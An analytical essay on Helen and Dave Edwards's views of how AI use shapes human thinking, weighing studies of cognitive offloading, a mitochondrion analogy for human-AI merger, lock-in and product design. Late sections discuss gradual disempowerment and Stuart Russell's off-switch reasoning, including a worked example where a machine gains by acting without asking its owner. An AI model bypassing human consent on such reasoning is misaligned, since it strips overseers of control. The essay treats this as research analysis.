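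Studying people's experiences is a reasonable way to find out what they go through. But to find out whether the three practices protect people, researchers would have to compare those who follow them with similar people who don't, and measure their thinking by something other than self-assessment. Distinguished reviewers can improve the concepts, but they can't replace that comparison. Edwards described no such comparison to Nevala, and she gave no sample size or rates.

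A bigger sample wouldn't settle how awareness, agency and accountability relate to authorship. Edwards first says they help to preserve it, and a little later describes them as its components. If they are components, people who lose them lose authorship by definition, and no data are needed to show it, but if they are causes, authorship has to be measured separately. "Quite clear" may be fair for the finding that people report these changes, but it's too strong for the advice.

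Product Impact Podcast draws on her idea to make the more testable claim that people who criticise and modify an AI system's output are learning, while people who copy and paste it are "atrophying".

### What studies of AI users have found

In January 2025, the hosts devoted a 30-minute briefing to Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025), which addresses roughly this question. Gerlich used surveys and interviews with 666 people of different ages and levels of education. Those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking, with a correlation of -0.68, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be no relationship. They also tended to do more cognitive offloading (0.72), and people who offloaded more tended to score lower on critical thinking (-0.75). Younger people depended on AI more and scored lower.

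In its notes, Artificiality treats offloading as the link between AI use and critical thinking, and warns that critical thinking could erode further as AI spreads. The study can't show this, because it measured everything at one point in time. The three correlations fit the reverse explanation equally well: people who find critical thinking hard offload more, and people who like to offload use more AI. Age and schooling could also affect both AI use and critical thinking.

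The correlations are also suspiciously large. Squaring the correlation of -0.68 gives 0.46, so AI use would account for nearly half of the variation in critical thinking, which is hard to believe of any single habit. Some of the questions may have measured the same thing twice.

Experiments can provide better evidence because the researchers decide who uses AI. Axios' *How AI is affecting me as a human (and journalist)* (2026) mentions one from the MIT Media Lab, in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed significantly lower cognitive engagement. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues assigned 54 people to write with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain activity. Connectivity between brain regions was weakest in the ChatGPT group. When asked to quote from the essay they had just written, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't do so correctly, compared with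 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

That study is about as close as anyone has come to a controlled version of Edwards's hours with Claude. But you would expect lower brain activity from someone saving effort on a task, and it isn't evidence of lasting harm. In the second session, when people had reason to expect to be asked for a quotation, most in every group said they could give one. This somewhat supports Edwards, since it suggests that people take in more of their work if they expect to answer for it.

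In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025) describe a larger experiment that measured learning itself. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised maths with only their notes and textbooks, with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a tutoring version that gave hints, designed with teachers, instead of answers. Compared with the students who had only notes and textbooks, the chatbot students did 48% better in practice and the tutored students did 127% better. All the students then sat an exam without AI. Compared with those who had practised without it, the chatbot students scored 17% lower and the tutored students scored about the same.

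In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in an interactive class. The students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time, but the test came straight after the lesson, so it didn't measure how much they retained.

So AI use affects thinking in different ways, and the copy-and-paste claim holds up fairly well. The Turkish result challenges Edwards's rule that offloading is fine while people set the goals. The chatbot students knew their goal was to solve the problems, but they still learned less because they skipped the steps. Edwards could reply that their goal should have been to learn maths.

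The students who used the chatbot also didn't think they had learned any less. This is good evidence for Edwards's worry that people drift without realising it, but it is less encouraging for awareness as a remedy, because the students hadn't noticed a problem.

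## How does Edwards think people and AI will change each other, and what should be done?

Helen Edwards expects people and AI to co-evolve, each adapting to changes in the other. She thinks this could go badly for people, but she won't forecast the details. Her caution comes from complexity science, which the hosts began discussing on the show in February 2023 and have returned to repeatedly.

### Emergence and forecasting

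The guest that February was David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute. He has since written, with John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, that an emergent property, one that a whole has and its parts lack, lets you replace a very long description with a short one. Air pressure is such a property, because no single molecule has a pressure. Nobody could follow all of the more than 10^22 molecules in a litre of air, but you can tell from the pressure alone whether a sealed bottle is about to burst.

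The philosopher Alicia Juarrero discussed her book *Context Changes Everything* on the podcast in October 2023. According to Edwards and Edwards, she argues that constraints, not just forceful pushes, can be causes, and that they allow order to form. At a roundabout, for example, the rule about giving way doesn't push any car, but it produces a steady flow of traffic that no driver planned. Helen Edwards said in the interview that the book felt as if it came from the future.

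Doyne Farmer, an Oxford complexity scientist, talked in December 2024 about economies, where the parts also adapt to one another. He simulates economies made up of many households and firms, each following its own rules, to see what they do together. He still thinks some prediction is possible. In May 2020 he and his colleagues forecast that the pandemic would cut British output by 21.5% in the second quarter, and it fell by about 22%.

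So a system can be complex and still predictable. Edwards's modesty about AI is still reasonable, because nobody has found a measure like air pressure for a society full of language models. But she should be just as modest about her own predictions, including a big one.

### The mitochondrion

Edwards told Kimberly Nevala on Pondering AI that people are driven to save mental effort. If they follow that drive all the way, she argued, they let machines choose the goals as well as do the work. She said "the one thing we do know from evolution" is that the partner who loses the ability to set its own goals gets subsumed. Her example is the mitochondrion, which was a free-living bacterium "doing its own little thing" until another cell swallowed it. Now it supplies the cell's energy and doesn't choose anything. She thinks people could end up like that unless culture, purpose and the need to matter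 counteract the drive to save effort.

The biology is roughly as she describes it. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* explains how a bacterium and its host come to depend on each other, one begins to dominate, and the bacterium's genes move into the host's nucleus. The host then makes the proteins those genes encode and sends them back to the bacterium, which probably cannot become independent again once it relies on them. According to *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer*, mitochondria keep fewer than 5% of the genes found in their free-living relatives. A human mitochondrion contains more than 1,000 proteins, but its own genome has fewer than 100 genes.

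Her general rule is less convincing. The bacterium seems to have moved in first and lost control afterwards, so losing control was a result of the merger and not obviously its cause. Dependence doesn't always lead to a merger either. Fig trees need fig wasps to pollinate them and the wasps need figs to breed in, yet they have remained separate organisms for tens of millions of years.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas had used the same example on her show in February 2026, but with the machine as the mitochondrion and humanity as the cell. According to the show's notes, he distinguished symbiosis, where two organisms live together, from symbiogenesis, where the partnership becomes something new that reproduces as a unit and neither partner can survive alone. He called the steam engine humanity's "mitochondrion" because engines burn energy for us, and about 7 billion of the world's 8 billion people couldn't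 exist without that.

The steam engine only partly fits his definition, because people and engines don't reproduce as a unit. The bigger problem is for Edwards, because if the analogy works with people in either role, we can't use it to predict which partner will end up in charge.

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, argues that the analogy would be literally true only if a human and an AI system became one evolutionary individual. According to Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, they would have to reproduce together and pass on their joint traits, so that natural selection could favour some pairs over others. Companies retrain today's language models and keep the improvements, but a model and its user don't reproduce together.

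He describes two ways this could change. AI systems might begin to copy themselves with variations, evolve into separate lineages and then pair up with people, much as the bacterium did with its host. Or parents might hand AI systems down to their children. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already proposed copying algorithms from the parents' devices to devices assigned to their children. A firm rule about who inherits which system would be enough, without any change to human DNA.

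Rainey's business example feels closer. A firm might put its routines, training and decision rules into an AI system, copy the system into a new setting and recruit people to work with it. Firms that copied themselves reliably would spread, and they would tend to keep employees who complied with the system, without anyone intending to subdue people or any machine rebelling.

If selection came to act on people and AI together, Rainey thinks people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, because nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees the dominant role to whoever started the process. Rainey, a biologist, therefore agrees with Edwards about where a merger could lead, but he attaches conditions that she left out and calls the analysis speculative. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even a composite that met some of these conditions would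 need further organisation to count as a single mind.

Edwards could drop most of the biology from her argument without weakening it much. A person can stop choosing her own goals within a year, and this requires neither offspring nor natural selection. The analogy is still useful as a warning about dependence that becomes very hard to reverse, and the mitochondrion is a good example of that.

### The transhumanism question

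Nevala told Edwards that this kind of talk would remind many listeners of transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. She also raised the worry that people are deliberately designing systems to hijack our biology.

Edwards replied that she hates "the T word" and that she and Dave are "unabashedly" not transhumanists, though she could understand the confusion. She then argued that people have a reason to have goals because their lives are finite. Many transhumanists would like to remove that limit on life, so I see no reason to doubt her denial.

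But Nevala had a point. Shortly before, Edwards had listed symbiogenesis among the hopeful possibilities, with people and machines "creating something completely new", though she admitted that some listeners would think it "absolute bonkers sci-fi". The mitochondrion, her example of what to avoid, is the textbook case of symbiogenesis. According to Rainey, the parts progressively lose their autonomy in every known transition of this kind. Edwards would need to explain how people could merge into something new and still set their own goals.

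Dave Edwards is at least as comfortable with the integration of synthetic and organic intelligence. In *We can be transformed if the integration of synthetic and organic intelligence* (2025), he wrote that we should make sure this integration serves human flourishing rather than resist it.

### Extinction and lock-in

At the end of the Pondering AI interview, Helen Edwards said that people have good reason to be anxious, because the story coming from the big AI companies is "pretty freaking scary". "But I don't think it's right," she added. She didn't say which story she meant, but soon afterwards she mentioned conversations about "UBI on the beach" (universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone), so she may have been thinking of mass unemployment as much as extinction.

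Her reason was that the world and human beings are more complex than that story allows. This is a fair objection to anyone who sounds certain, but it doesn't make the frightening forecasts false, and someone who takes emergence seriously should hesitate to rule them out.

Edwards thinks the nearer danger is "quite a significant lock-in". Lock-in happens when people build so much around an early choice that it becomes too hard to change later, as with the QWERTY keyboard layout. She wishes somebody had argued more loudly for her kind of caution when social media began, because society is now trying to undo the damage. She also complains that she can't easily move ChatGPT's memory of her to Claude, which is a small example of lock-in.

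In *Existential risk of AI*, the hosts asked whether AI will kill us all and admitted that they had "largely avoided" the question until then (Edwards and Edwards, 2023). They gave no verdict in the notes, but they named three premises behind the fear: we will build an intelligence that outsmarts us, we won't be able to control it, and it will do things we don't want.

The absorption Helen Edwards described in 2026 could happen even with a system that did everything people asked, if it left them with less and less to decide. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that this sort of "gradual disempowerment" could end in catastrophe, so the near danger she describes and the companies' frightening story may be less separate than she suggests.

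Mark Nitzberg, an earlier guest and the executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, worked directly on the control problem. The Artificiality Institute's *Mark Nitzberg* (2022) is about what it would take to design AI that benefits people. Stuart Russell, who founded the center, thinks machines should be uncertain about what people want, so that the machines have a reason to let people stop them.

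Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth -10. If it goes ahead without asking her, the average result is a gain of 2. If it asks first and she knows what she wants, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which raises the average to 6. But if she has lost track of what she wants and answers at random, the average gain from asking is only 1, so the machine does better by acting without asking.

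Edwards's concern bears on Nitzberg's field because Russell's approach relies on people whose judgment is worth consulting, and Edwards worries about how people keep that judgment.

Edwards is optimistic about human complexity, but she takes no position in the 2023 notes or the 2026 interview on how likely people are to lose control of AI or how governments should regulate it.

### Does caution cost nothing?

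Edwards presents her approach as a precaution. She told Nevala that if the machines are "just stochastic parrots", "then no harm, no foul", meaning that people will have been careful when they didn't need to be.

This understates her own position. She also holds that AI changes people's thinking whether or not it is intelligent. If she is right, a parrot calls for at least as much care as a wise partner, because a wise partner might set good goals for someone, while a parrot would only supply likely words.

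Caution also has drawbacks. Suppose a teacher spends an extra 20 minutes each school day working out her own lesson before she asks an AI system for one. Over 180 days, that comes to 60 hours. She may decide the time is well spent, but she would have to compare it with what else she could do for her pupils. Social media, Edwards's own example, got rid of old gatekeepers, which she likes, and a more cautious start might have left them in place.

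Eric Schwitzgebel's warning that errors in either direction could be catastrophic applies to giving machines moral standing in case they deserve it, a more demanding kind of caution that Edwards isn't asking for. Most of what she recommends takes little effort and is easy to abandon if it proves unnecessary, which is a better defence than saying it has no downsides.

### Designing something else

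Helen Edwards's own remedies are mostly things a person can practise. *Real resilience comes from embracing things that can't be captured in data* (Edwards, 2026), an April 2026 essay that is probably hers, recommends resisting convenience and learning to operate in real uncertainty. The ideas for changing AI products are either the hosts' joint work or Dave's.

Helen and Dave Edwards developed the idea of a "mind for our minds" together. They first presented it at a House of Beautiful Business event and began a summer series about it in June 2023. Dave Edwards explained the name on Pondering AI by referring to Steve Jobs's description of the computer as a bicycle for the mind. A bicycle goes where you steer it, but an AI system works out what you probably want, so it can influence where you go as well as how fast you get there. In his 2025 essay, he wrote that a good AI system would step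 back at the right times.

He contrasts this with the intimacy economy, in which people give AI systems deep personal knowledge in return for better help. It follows the attention economy, where companies sell the time people spend looking at screens. D. Graham Burnett, a Princeton historian of science who came on the show in 2025, campaigns against the "fracking" of human attention. Dave Edwards used the same image with Nevala, saying that companies break attention into little bits they can sell. Intimacy would give them more information to use. A social media app might notice that someone is awake at 3 a.m. A chatbot might also know that she is awake because she is thinking of leaving her husband.

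His answer is to build products "for people, not from people" and to let a system's access to someone's private life grow or shrink with that person's trust in it. But helpful and exploitative systems need the same information. They differ largely in who pays and what the company may do with the data, which no interface can settle. Dave Edwards noted that advertising is already coming into free AI products.

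Dave Edwards also objects to treating an AI agent as the whole product. Early in 2026, investors sold shares in business software companies because they expected agents to replace the software. He thought this made little sense, because an agent that tells a salesperson whom to call needs a record of who called last week, what was said and what happened next, and the existing software holds much of that history. He would put agents inside something more like an institution, where people and AI work together and the agent checks in. He called an agent that acts without your knowledge "a bit harebrained". His criticism seems right for an agent handling sales strategy, but weaker for a task like filtering spam.

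The hosts' most recent design idea is unDesign. In *Becoming Synthetic*, Edwards and Edwards (2025) describe the history of design as an effort to reduce people's uncertainty about what to do. They propose using the unknown and unplanned as material, and designing the space in which an outcome can emerge instead of the outcome itself. This is close to Juarrero's point about constraints. A writing assistant designed this way might offer two contradictory openings and wait for the writer to respond.

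It is hard to know what would count as unDesign failing, and people don't want an encounter with the unknown when they are doing something routine, such as paying a bill. But the Turkish school experiment gives the general idea some support, since limiting a chatbot to hints prevented the harm to learning.

Any such compromise will be hard to sell to people who regard AI as salvation or as evil. Steven Sloman said on the show in February 2026 that attitudes to AI have begun to resemble sacred values, which are moral rules that people follow whatever the consequences. According to the show's notes, he thinks people usually take these values from their communities, and that an issue seems harder to resolve and provokes more outrage once people see it this way. He would like people to weigh consequences more often, partly because doing so shows them how little they know. He grants that sacred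 values are useful, since we tend to trust a person who won't lie more than one who decides each time whether to lie.

Staying the author of your own mind could also become a sacred value. "No harm, no foul" is a claim about consequences, so a critic can answer it by adding up the harms. A critic would have much less to discuss with someone who held that people must do their own thinking whatever the consequences.
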